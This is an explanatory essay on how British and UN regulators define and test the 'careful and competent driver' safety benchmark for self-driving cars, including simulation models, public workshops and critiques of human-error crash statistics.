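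Whether delay is a good reason depends on how long it lasts, and the department doesn't put a figure on it. If cars at the careful and competent level, with 0.8 crashes per million miles, took over all the town's driving today, they would have 800 crashes in ten years. Cars built to a stricter standard would have 0.5 per million, but until they arrived, people would go on driving and crashing 200 times a year. Waiting for the stricter standard would therefore bring the ten-year total to 650 crashes if the delay were one year, but 950 if it were three. With a two-year delay, the total would be 800 under either standard.

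This comparison assumes that the first cars never improve. If they reached 0.5 by themselves after two years on the road, they would have 560 crashes over the decade, and a delay of more than about five months would make the stricter standard the worse choice. The department's case is strongest if software improves quickly once companies deploy it. Some workshop participants feared that the service would get worse instead. One driver in Leicester predicted that companies would start with an excellent service and that "things start getting diluted over the years".

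Some of the 80 respondents to the call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low. Some said it suggested that the government accepted the present number of deaths and serious injuries. That criticism seems mistaken if the standard means what the department says, because average drivers cause the present number and careful ones would cause fewer. In the town, matching the careful driver removes 60 per cent of crashes. The criticism would be reasonable if officials applied the phrase loosely, to mean something like ordinary decent driving.

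Other respondents argued that a system that sees in every direction and never looks at a phone should be held to a higher standard than a human driver. They also expected the public to judge machines more severely than people. The consultation cites some evidence for this from a report by DG Cities, a consultancy, which found that raising the standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. If people refuse to ride in cars that meet only the lower standard, adopting that standard may not bring the benefits sooner.

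Respondents proposed several alternatives, including a requirement that automated vehicles be ten times safer than human drivers and "Vision Zero", the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road. A multiple is hard to misread, but someone would still have to specify which human driver it refers to. In the town, ten times safer means 0.2 crashes per million miles if the comparison is with the average driver, and 0.08 if it is with the careful driver.

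### What 84 people made of the phrase

The Department for Transport also commissioned research on public opinion. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a Norfolk village. DG Cities ran the project with two other firms. In all, 84 people took part, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately in each place. They learned about automated vehicles from a video and an expert, discussed casualty figures, sorted scenarios and types of evidence, and answered a survey before and after. The researchers picked the places for their variety and didn't recruit a representative sample, so the percentages can't be read as national opinion.

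Before the workshops, 38 per cent of those surveyed thought careful and competent driving was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73 per cent did. Most of the shift came from people who had been unsure, while the share who said no fell only from 17 to 11 per cent.

The organisers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving. According to the Department for Transport, most people thought the average driver unacceptable as a benchmark. People accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it was a higher standard than that, which the phrase alone had not made clear. The researchers recommended criteria that would tie the benchmark to "the standard of the very best drivers".

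The draft principles guarantee less. They set the standard of a careful and competent driver above that of an average one, which in the town could mean any rate below 2.0 crashes per million miles. The workshops are decent evidence that people who think about the standard for a few hours will accept a demanding version of it, but weak evidence that they would accept whatever version regulators end up applying.

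Participants disagreed about how many people drive this well. Most drivers thought the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers did. One non-driver in Stirling put the figure at half of all drivers, while others there thought "careful and competent" should describe the top 5 per cent. Casualty statistics mostly reinforced what people already believed. People who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, and people who didn't thought it was high. A few non-drivers near Acle did change their minds, one after thinking about how often they heard of accidents on the A47, a nearby main road.

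Some participants rejected the comparison with humans altogether. Non-drivers near Acle drew an analogy with surgery, where they expected automated systems to exceed human standards instead of copying them. A non-driver in Leicester defended the comparison as fair, arguing that we don't ban every driver who has one accident, so we should give automated cars the same chance.

The participants were less forgiving when they discussed particular crashes. They rarely thought the circumstances excused a crash, and tended to say that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. In practice, their careful and competent driver was close to the ideal one. The researchers concluded from this that regulators need to explain what the benchmark can realistically deliver, because a vehicle could meet it and still have crashes that the public thinks it should have avoided.

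No participant wanted private companies to set the standard. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. These answers don't fit well with the draft UN guidance, which would let each manufacturer explain how it determines what such a driver would do.

### After the consultation closed

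The consultation on the draft principles ended on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. Industry bodies backed the proposed safety level. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, calls it "a materially higher bar than the average driver" and the right choice if there is to be a single standard. techUK also wants more guidance and asks the government to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a strong foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

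Lawyers at Stewarts, a British firm, objected to the draft's wording more than to the level it set. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say the firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, while the draft asks them only to "seek" to minimise it. They also think "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than what a careful and competent driver owes them. They have a point, since a driver can be considerate and still pass a cyclist too closely.

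The wording could still change. techUK notes that the department has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. It expects a consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year.

### The driver in the UN regulation

The UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, one for each of two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add identical rules to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

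The text that went to the vote, as the British consultation quotes it, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It introduces this requirement "as a general concept", and leaves what such a driver would do to be defined in the detailed provisions and by whoever applies them. After the vote, the UN agency responsible summarised the level as matching or exceeding a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report from the Emirati news agency WAM.

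The summary leaves out "careful", probably for brevity, but the word adds something that "competent" doesn't cover. Drivers at the workshops near Acle associated competence with knowledge and keeping to the rules, and care with attitude and behaviour. One driver in Stirling wondered whether passing a driving test shows that someone is competent but not that they are careful. On the street with the parked vans, a driver with the competence to hold the car steady at 30 km/h also needs the care to consider whether 30 is too fast.

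Regulators can mean different people by "a careful and competent driver". The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment for automated lane keeping in which this driver is someone good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. That standard is much stricter than "better than average", and more concrete, because examiners already know how to recognise such a person. A Leicester participant who had taught driving for 22 years suggested a similar standard, an experienced driving instructor.

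### A positive balance of risks

The German ethics commission's 2017 standard, a "positive balance of risks", compares automated driving with human driving without specifying a good driver. Human driving includes drunk, tired and reckless driving, so the natural reading makes the average driver the benchmark. The ADS with 1.2 crashes per million miles would meet this standard in the town, but it would fail a British or UN test based on the careful driver's crash rate.

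The German test is easier in that respect but harder in another, because a manufacturer can't pass it just by showing that the car indicates, keeps its distance and slows for hazards as a good driver would. A car that does all this still fails if it causes more harm than the driving it replaces, perhaps because other drivers keep running into the back of it. The British Act combines both approaches in its two aims. This protects the public against a car that follows good driving practice but does harm, and against one that improves the statistics only by being safer than drunk drivers.

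### The reasonable driver in court

Courts routinely compare drivers with a human standard. In a negligence claim, the injured person tries to show that the driver took less care than a reasonable driver would have, and that this caused the injury. The reasonable driver is much like the careful and competent one, and the standard is no lower for an inexperienced driver. Koopman and Widen have proposed holding the "computer driver" to the same test.

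Under this proposal, the fleet's record would not excuse a particular act. Suppose an ADS has halved the number of crashes in a city, and one of its cars drives through a red light and hits a cyclist. By the standard of a positive balance of risks, deploying the car is still justified. In a negligence claim, the court would ask only whether a reasonable driver would have gone through the light. It would ignore the fleet's record, just as it would ignore a human defendant's thirty years without an accident. The cyclist's lawyers would have to show how the car drove, but they would not have to find the error in the software, which could be slow and expensive.

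The test has limits as a way of deciding which cars to allow on the road, because courts apply it after an injury and each answer covers one event. Courts could reach different answers in similar cases, making it harder for developers to know what to build. The British draft is meant to provide some of the same benefit earlier, by having behaviour judged before authorisation. The department adds that the same principles could later help officials decide whether a vehicle's driving in a collision was good enough.

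Holding a machine to a human standard could also excuse it for human limitations. One suggestion in the call for evidence was that automated vehicles should beat the 1.6 seconds that courts consider a reasonable time for a human to perceive a hazard and respond. At 48 km/h (30 mph), a driver travels about 21 metres in 1.6 seconds. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, a driver who takes that long to brake hits the child at full speed and may still have acted reasonably. An ADS that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in a little over 19 metres.

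Suppose the ADS could have responded in half a second but waited 1.6 seconds, perhaps because its developers wanted to avoid false alarms. A court that compared it strictly with a reasonable human might find nothing wrong. Another court could decide that a reasonable driver uses the abilities she has, so a driver with faster reactions must use them. Many of the workshop participants would have agreed with the second court. They expected the machine to be careful and competent, and they also wanted it to use its quicker reactions and all-round vision.

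## How is careful human driving turned into a test?

An approval authority has to judge a car before any crash, whereas a court judges a driver after one. The authority therefore has to turn "careful and competent" driving into a test the car can pass or fail. Testers can do this in two main ways. They can simulate how a model driver would handle a dangerous situation and require the car to avoid any crash that driver would have avoided. Or they can watch the car drive and mark its behaviour, as an examiner marks a learner.

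The wording of a rule often determines which test method fits. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) shows this with UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation specifies a following distance, which testers only have to measure. It also bans collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so someone must establish which collisions a good driver could have prevented, and a model driver is one way to do that. The regulation also requires the car to move steadily enough in its lane to avoid confusing other people, but it gives no measure of steadiness, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate the behaviour and the authority has to judge it.

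### The model drivers in Regulation 157

The regulation from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, describes three dangers. Another car may cut in, the car ahead may brake suddenly, or it may leave the lane and reveal something slower in front. For each danger, testers simulate many combinations of speed, distance and sideways movement. If the model driver avoids a collision, it counts as preventable, and the ADS must avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, although the ADS is expected to avoid some of these as well.

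The regulation offers two model drivers and states only that "guidance can be taken" from them. Researchers often call them the Japanese model and the fuzzy model. These are their values for a cut-in on a dry road:

| | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The other car is moving across, and a danger score rises above zero |
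| Time before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Less than 2 s to collision | None |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | 6 m/s² |

The Japanese model can only brake hard. Its braking limit rises to 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front. The fuzzy model can also slow down gently. It first checks whether the other car will close the sideways gap within the time the ADS car needs to pass it completely, plus a tenth of a second. If so, the model calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1.

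The first score compares the actual gap with a safe following distance, using a formula much like the one in RSS. The formula assumes that the other car might brake at 7 metres per second squared and that a comfortable rate for the model driver is 4. The second score stays at zero until a collision is close. While it is zero, the model brakes at 4 times the first score, so a first score of 0.5 produces gentle braking of 2. Once the second score rises above zero, braking increases from 4 towards 6.

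*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) similarly interprets the legal phrase for a model driver, with "careful" meaning that it notices a risk in time and "competent" meaning that it handles the risk well. Trained drivers performed emergency stops to supply the Japanese model's parameters. This makes some sense, because ordinary driving rarely shows how well someone can brake. But these drivers had come to a test track to brake hard, so they were expecting to do it.

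### One cut-in with two verdicts

This example is invented, but the models' values come from the regulation. An ADS is driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). A car in the next lane, 24 metres ahead, is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It starts moving into the ADS's lane at a steady sideways speed of 1 metre per second. At that moment, the sides of the two cars are 1.7 metres apart. Each car is 4.5 metres long. The gap ahead of the ADS shrinks by 10 metres every second.

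The Japanese model takes over at the wheel:

1. After 0.375 seconds, the other car has strayed far enough for the model to notice.
2. The model spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk and another 0.75 before it brakes, so braking starts at 1.525 seconds.
3. By then, 15.25 metres of the gap have gone and 8.75 remain. At the present closing speed, the cars are less than a second from contact.
4. The model needs about 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed. It hits the car at a closing speed of about 12 km/h.

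The collision is therefore unpreventable, and an ADS that had it would be excused.

Under the fuzzy model, by contrast, the same collision is preventable, so an ADS that failed to avoid it would fall short of the benchmark. The other car needs 1.7 seconds to close the sideways gap, while the ADS car would need 3.3 seconds to get past, so the model reacts as soon as the other car starts to move across and begins to brake 0.75 seconds later. Even if it never brakes harder than the comfortable 4 metres per second squared, it uses about 21.6 metres of the gap and has more than 2 metres left.

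Under the Japanese model, a crash counts as preventable if the starting gap is more than about 24.7 metres, while the fuzzy model puts the threshold somewhere between 18 and 22 metres. The fuzzy model sets the stricter standard here, even though it brakes less hard, because it starts braking three-quarters of a second earlier.

### What gets lost when testers simplify the traffic

In the example, the other car kept a constant speed and crossed at a constant rate. Regulation 157 makes the same assumptions. Testers can't simulate every possible movement of every car, so they describe a situation with a short list of numbers, which lets them vary it and estimate how common it is. But this simplification can change who crashes in the simulation.

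In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) measured this effect using drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cases in which the car ahead left the lane, and 482 in which it braked. Since nobody had crashed in the recordings, they ran each event ten times, with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. They tested four driver models, first with the other cars moving as recorded and then with simplified movements. A run failed if the cars collided or, in separate tests, if they came dangerously close to colliding.

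The driver models gave different results even when the researchers used the recorded movements. In 3,620 cut-in runs, the Japanese model collided 538 times and the fuzzy model 387 times. In 4,820 runs with a braking car ahead, the Japanese model collided 1,303 times and the fuzzy model 15 times. The gap in the braking runs is partly because the researchers used a version of the Japanese model that did not react until a collision was less than 2 seconds away and ignored the other car's braking. In the regulation's version, the model starts to perceive the danger when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared.

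Simplifying the movements changed many of the verdicts. For cut-ins, the results were generally closer to the recorded ones when the researchers added the other car's average acceleration to the regulation's list of numbers. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made the results a worse match, because it gave the model driver less time and created dangers that were absent from the recording. In cases where the car ahead braked, the assumption that it slowed at a constant rate hid many of the failures.

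In the invented cut-in, if the gap starts at 25 metres instead of 24, the Japanese model avoids the collision by about 30 centimetres. But if the other car is also slowing down at that distance, by only 1 metre per second squared, the model hits it. A tester who left that braking out of the description would call the collision preventable and blame an ADS for a crash that the model driver would also have had.

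De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require testers to justify whatever simplification they choose. They don't claim to know which of the four models best represents a good driver, which would require comparing the models with people.

### The models against real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman made that comparison in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), using 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each event, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and other data, deleted the volunteer's braking, and let each model driver take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

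The Japanese model braked in 34 of the events. It braked later than the volunteer in 27 of those, and the median delay over the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The three crashes happened when the other car moved across quickly. The Japanese model starts to react only after the other car has moved a fixed distance sideways, and its reaction time is also fixed, however urgent the situation. In the invented example, a car crossing at 2 metres per second instead of 1 would enter the ADS's path after 0.85 seconds, and the model would start to brake about half a second later. Most people brake sooner. In 63 per cent of the near-crashes, the volunteer braked while the other car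 was still entirely in its own lane.

The comparison slightly favours the volunteers, because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, since only 3 of the 685 cut-ins they started with were crashes. They also left out events in which the driver was distracted. On the other hand, two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the researchers identified events partly by harsh braking, which a careful driver might have avoided by slowing down sooner. They believe their sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful and competent ones.

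If they are right, the Japanese model is a poor benchmark, because a model of a careful and competent driver shouldn't crash where fairly ordinary people didn't. A regulator who relied on it could excuse an ADS for a collision that a typical driver would have avoided. However, three crashes are too few to estimate how often the model fails, and the study covered only cut-ins.

The fuzzy model's less obvious fault is that it can brake too early. Suppose a car in the next lane wobbles slightly, as cars often do, and then cuts in sharply two seconds later. The fuzzy model may have braked at the wobble, so it has slowed down before the real danger begins. Olleja and colleagues point out that this could make a collision look preventable when even a careful human could not have avoided it. For cyclists and passengers, a benchmark that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient. But it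 would still be a strange definition of a human driver, and a real car that copied it might brake for neighbouring cars that never leave their lanes. Olleja and colleagues suggest giving both models a measure of urgency, such as how soon the other car's sideways movement will bring it into the driver's path.

Both models can only brake. The researchers had to leave out events in which the volunteer had steered away, so the test doesn't cover a driver who escapes by swerving into an empty lane.

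### The speed the model driver starts with

Simulations like these begin when the danger appears, and the model driver starts at the speed the car was already travelling. This is usually reasonable when another vehicle cuts in on a motorway, but on a residential street it can leave out most of what makes a driver careful.

Suppose the car in the earlier stopping example was an ADS passing a school. It was doing 30 km/h past the parked vans when a child ran out 6 metres ahead, and it hit her at about 24 km/h. The manufacturer then simulates an attentive human driver who starts at the same speed, has equally good brakes and needs 1.15 seconds to react (the Japanese model's total). The car would travel more than 9 metres in that time, so the simulated driver hits the child at 30 km/h, before braking. The manufacturer can truthfully claim that its car hit the child more slowly than an attentive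 human would have.

A parent might reply that a careful driver would not have been doing 30 km/h past parked vans outside a school. A driver with the same slow reactions travelling at 15 km/h would have hit the child at about 2 km/h. These figures are invented, but the two sides could accept them and still disagree, because the manufacturer has compared reactions and the parent is comparing the whole drive.

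The same objection applies to any benchmark driver who is only alert, including the never-distracted "ideal human driver" in the consultation on *Automated vehicles*. Such a driver sets a demanding standard for the last second before a crash. Whether the driver is also careful depends on the speed at which the simulation starts, and if that speed comes from the machine, the machine is partly being judged against its own driving. Testers could instead base the model driver's speed on how careful people approach that kind of street. They would then have to decide which people count as careful and how slowly they drive.

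### Marking the drive instead of the crash

A driving examiner can fail a learner for passing parked vans too fast, even when the pavement is empty and no child runs out. This method suits the conduct reading of "safe", which judges how a car is driven.

*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulation testing focuses too much on collisions. It describes a car that finds its way through a busy car park, identifies an empty space and then parks across two. This isn't competent parking, but the usual measures, such as time to collision, don't detect a problem because the car hasn't hit anything.

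The proposed alternative is a large grid. The rows are tasks a driver must be able to handle, such as responding to members of the public who are directing traffic after a crash. The columns are ten qualities of a good driver, including patience, anticipation and "roadmanship". Each cell holds measurements of one quality in one task. When people are directing traffic, for example, the measure of awareness might be how soon the car detects them, and the measure of caution how much stopping distance it leaves. Testers combine the measurements into a score for each task and then for the car as a whole.

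This would catch the bad parking, but Reddy and colleagues only propose it and leave the demonstration to future work. They want to take the pass marks from data on "optimal driving", so somebody has to choose whose driving is optimal. With a single total score, excellent parking could also make up for impatient driving around cyclists, unless each task has its own minimum. Reddy and colleagues also assume that a car that meets the standard will achieve a positive balance of risks, which seems likely, but only crash data can confirm it.

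Officials are developing something similar from existing driving tests. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles*, they applied the framework that driving examiners use to the behaviour of these vehicles. They intend the competencies first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and expect them to support full authorisation later. The Dutch assessment, with its benchmark of a driver fit for examiner training, would also judge a car's behaviour in several categories. A participant in the British workshops independently proposed the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

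Examiners have long experience of recognising good driving, but their judgements are hard to turn into software requirements. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions as they go. Researchers then look for a formula that matches those opinions. If the assessors usually objected to gaps under 1.6 seconds, for example, 1.6 seconds could become the criterion. So far, the researchers have shown that this can work for following distance on motorways. Extending it to every situation, and to the driving cultures of different European countries, would take far more work. The method also shifts the sorites problem to the assessors, who will disagree about gaps close to the limit, such as 1.5 seconds.

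A marked drive can miss rare emergencies. An examiner might ride with a car for weeks and never see a child run out. This is tolerable in a forty-minute test of a human, because a sensible driver can draw on a lifetime of seeing, predicting and avoiding things when something odd happens. A machine may lack that general ability. Uber's test car could keep its lane and its speed, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing. Testers therefore need simulations and test tracks for emergencies, which again raises the question of how well a model driver should do.

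### What the British draft asks of a car

The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* show what a behavioural standard looks like as law. When the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, he or she must have "particular regard" to them. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as diversions;
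2. stay under control at all times and drive smoothly, even when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather, and keep safe margins;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
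8. respond safely to the emergency services and other officials;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits, and have a plan for when they might exceed them;
10. suit the territory where they will operate.

Most of the list comes from behaviours that members of the public and respondents to the call for evidence associated with good drivers. The department added the ninth and tenth items because machines need them. It left other rules to cover cyber security, explainability and the moment when a car hands control back to a person.

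The third and fourth principles deal with the school street better than a crash simulation does. A car that responds "proactively" to a row of vans slows down before anyone appears, and an assessor can check whether it did. After a collision, an official applying the principles could ask why the car was travelling at 30 km/h, as well as how quickly it braked.

But the draft doesn't define a safe margin, specify how far ahead a proactive driver looks, or rank its principles. If a car can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line, the first principle may conflict with the seventh. A human examiner would probably settle this with common sense, but a developer has to settle it before the software is finished, and two developers could reasonably choose different answers.

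### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

A respondent to the call for evidence and a workshop participant both suggested a simpler test. Automated vehicles would have to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of them. This would cover everything the other methods might miss, because a crash rate includes collisions from any cause, such as a slow reaction or a high speed.

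The government rejected the idea mainly because the minister has to decide before a vehicle is in general use, when there are hardly any crashes to count. Simulations, test tracks and trials can show how a car drives, but for some years British pilots will be too small and too local to prove a crash rate.

Suppose careful drivers have 0.8 crashes per million miles, as in the invented town, and a pilot fleet of 100 cars drives 3 million miles in a year. A fleet as safe as those drivers would average 2.4 crashes over that distance. A fleet with twice their crash rate would average 4.8, but it would still have about a one-in-seven chance of having two or fewer that year and looking safe. Deaths are rarer than crashes, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that an automated vehicle is about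 twice as good as human drivers in Germany on fatal accidents.

The consultation also gives reasons to doubt the human figures used in the comparison. Danger varies between types of road, official statistics don't include every collision, and some police forces have had trouble collecting their data. A target based on poor figures could be too easy, or so hard that no company could meet it and nobody would benefit from self-driving cars.

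These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of allowing a vehicle on the road, but weaker reasons for having no figure at all. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to report every year on the whole fleet's performance, and the draft commits it to assessing whether the vehicles match careful and competent drivers and whether they make the roads safer. The minister can't do that without comparing the fleet with some human crash rate, and will face the same gaps in the police data. If officials choose the rate only after seeing the results, they can easily explain away a disappointing year.

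The government could instead publish a provisional figure now, along with the mileage at which that figure will start to count. With ten times as many cars, the invented fleet would average 24 crashes a year if it matched careful drivers and 48 if it crashed twice as often. Chance would very rarely make a fleet of one kind look like the other.

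## Would removing human error make driving safe?

Politicians often argue for self-driving cars by citing the percentage of crashes to which human drivers contribute. The British government opened its consultation in June 2026 by saying, in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), that the technology "could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contribute to 88 per cent of reported collisions. The American equivalent is 94 per cent. Both percentages come from real crash records, but neither measures how many crashes a machine would prevent. If machines did prevent all those crashes, they would easily beat the average driver and probably the careful one too, so it would hardly matter which of the two they had to match.

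### The American 94 per cent

The American figure comes from a survey in which investigators went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports the results for 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in another 2 per cent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

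NHTSA warns in the same document that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. But the website Visual Expert points out that NHTSA's own website claimed that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error".

Investigators who look for the last failure before a crash tend to end up at the driver. Suppose a road has an unlit bend that is too sharp for its speed limit, and a driver takes it slightly too fast on a wet night and hits a tree. The driver's misjudgement came last, even though the bend may have been dangerous for thirty years. In the survey, road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. Investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed a mechanical fault.

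Road-safety campaigners object to the figure for this reason. Leah Shahum, who runs the Vision Zero Network, says in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the "myth" keeps communities from adopting effective policies and street designs. A lower speed limit or a better crossing can prevent a crash even if the driver makes the same mistake.

### Britain's 88 per cent

*Automated vehicles* takes the British figure from an earlier Department for Transport paper, *Self-driving vehicles*, which says that human error was a contributory factor in 88 per cent of all recorded collisions in 2020. A police officer who attends a collision can choose up to six contributory factors from a list and mark each as "very likely" or "possible", according to the UK government's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties*. These choices are the officer's opinion, usually formed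 without a full investigation, and don't assign blame.

Suppose a boy looking at his phone steps out from behind a badly parked van on a wet evening, and a car travelling at the 30 mph speed limit hits him. The police officer might record a slippery road, a blocked view, a driver going too fast for the conditions and a pedestrian who failed to look. The collision would count towards the percentage of crashes involving human error, but also towards the percentages involving wet roads and parked vehicles. An ADS might have avoided the boy by passing the van slowly, or it might also have hit him at 30 mph.

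The official figure of 88 per cent for human error presumably combines several groups of factors in the police data, since the largest group in 2022, "behaviour or inexperience", appeared in 63 per cent of collisions. The figure also depends on which collisions have any factors recorded, and the data for 2020 covered only 66 per cent of those reported. If the 88 per cent refers only to the collisions covered, officers recorded human error in about 58 per cent of all reported collisions, and nobody knows how many of the collisions without recorded factors involved it.

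The factors police record also depend on the form they use. Some forces have moved to a shorter list of factors, and in 2024 their officers recorded a driver exceeding the speed limit in 14 per cent of collisions, compared with 7 per cent in forces still using the old list. Drivers probably weren't speeding twice as much in those places. A fuller investigation can also change which factors are recorded. The UK government's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* reports that investigators eventually recorded speeding or driving too fast for the conditions in 35 per cent of fatal collisions in 2021, more than any other single factor.

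Ministers have made the claim stronger by changing a few words. Insurance Times' *88% of road collisions caused by human error* quotes Trudy Harrison, then a transport minister, as saying that human error "caused" around 88 per cent of collisions. In the foreword to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, a later minister attributed the 88 per cent to "human driver error". But the police also record errors by pedestrians. The most common factor in the 2024 data, "ineffective observation", covers drivers, riders and pedestrians together, and self-driving cars won't make pedestrians look before they cross.

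The Department for Transport also uses the 88 per cent figure to support an engineering institution's claim that a self-driving vehicle will make one error for every 10,000 that human drivers make. The figure can't support that claim, because it describes human drivers' crashes and doesn't measure how often a machine goes wrong.

Roads can become safer without replacing human drivers, even if human error contributes to most accidents. In 1988 a minister told Parliament that British studies from the 1970s had found that human error contributed to 95 per cent of accidents, according to Hansard (1988), the official record. Britain's road deaths have fallen substantially since the 1970s, while humans have continued to do the driving.

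Estimates of how many collisions a machine would avoid are much lower. Researchers at TRL, a British transport laboratory, studied collisions involving one or two vehicles and estimated that replacing one of the vehicles with a Level 4 vehicle would avoid 22 per cent of them, according to Road Safety GB's *Autonomous vehicles ‘to reduce collisions by 22%'*. The European Transport Safety Council's *Automation could reduce collisions by 22% by 2040 say UK researchers* (2019) instead describes the result as 22 per cent fewer collisions on all roads by 2040. That seems too high, because TRL assumed that only 8 to 19 per cent of cars would be automated by then. Even at 19 per cent, only about a third of two-car collisions would involve an automated car, if cars collided at random. Avoiding 22 per cent of those would reduce two-car collisions by about 7 per cent.

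### What better perception would prevent

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the survey behind the American 94 per cent. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. They read the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five types, described in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020):

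| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only this type |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Swerving the wrong way, overcorrecting | 23% |
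| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what someone else will do | 17% |

The last three shares overlap, because one crash can involve several errors.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself. They assumed that these vehicles would notice hazards better than people and would never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same decisions and mistakes as human drivers. Such vehicles would prevent the 33 per cent of crashes that involved incapacitation or only a sensing error, but the other 67 per cent could still happen.

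NHTSA's figures imply that a failure to recognise a hazard was the critical reason in about 39 per cent of crashes, well above the 23 per cent that Mueller and colleagues expected better sensing alone to prevent. The two studies classified errors differently, but part of the gap probably consists of crashes in which the driver noticed a hazard late and was also driving too fast. Better sensing might not have prevented those crashes. In the earlier example of the parked vans, the faster car hit the child even though it reacted as quickly as the slower one.

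The one-third estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it assumes that sensors work perfectly and systems never malfunction. It could be too low because it assumes that machines predict and steer no better than people, and because it leaves a crash in the total even if better sensing alone would have prevented it. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) notes that the sample covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it misses the hours when many people drive home drunk or tired. The data also ended in 2007, before most drivers had a smartphone to distract them. An up-to-date survey covering the whole day might well find more crashes that a self-driving car would prevent.

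### Will the cars keep human habits?

Many of the remaining crashes in the study involved choices about speed, following distance and obeying traffic law, which the designers of an ADS make through its rules, cost weights and training data. If designers make these choices as human drivers do, many of these crashes will still happen. Mueller and colleagues conclude that safety has to take priority when it conflicts with what passengers want. IIHS suggests, for example, that the cars should drive more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

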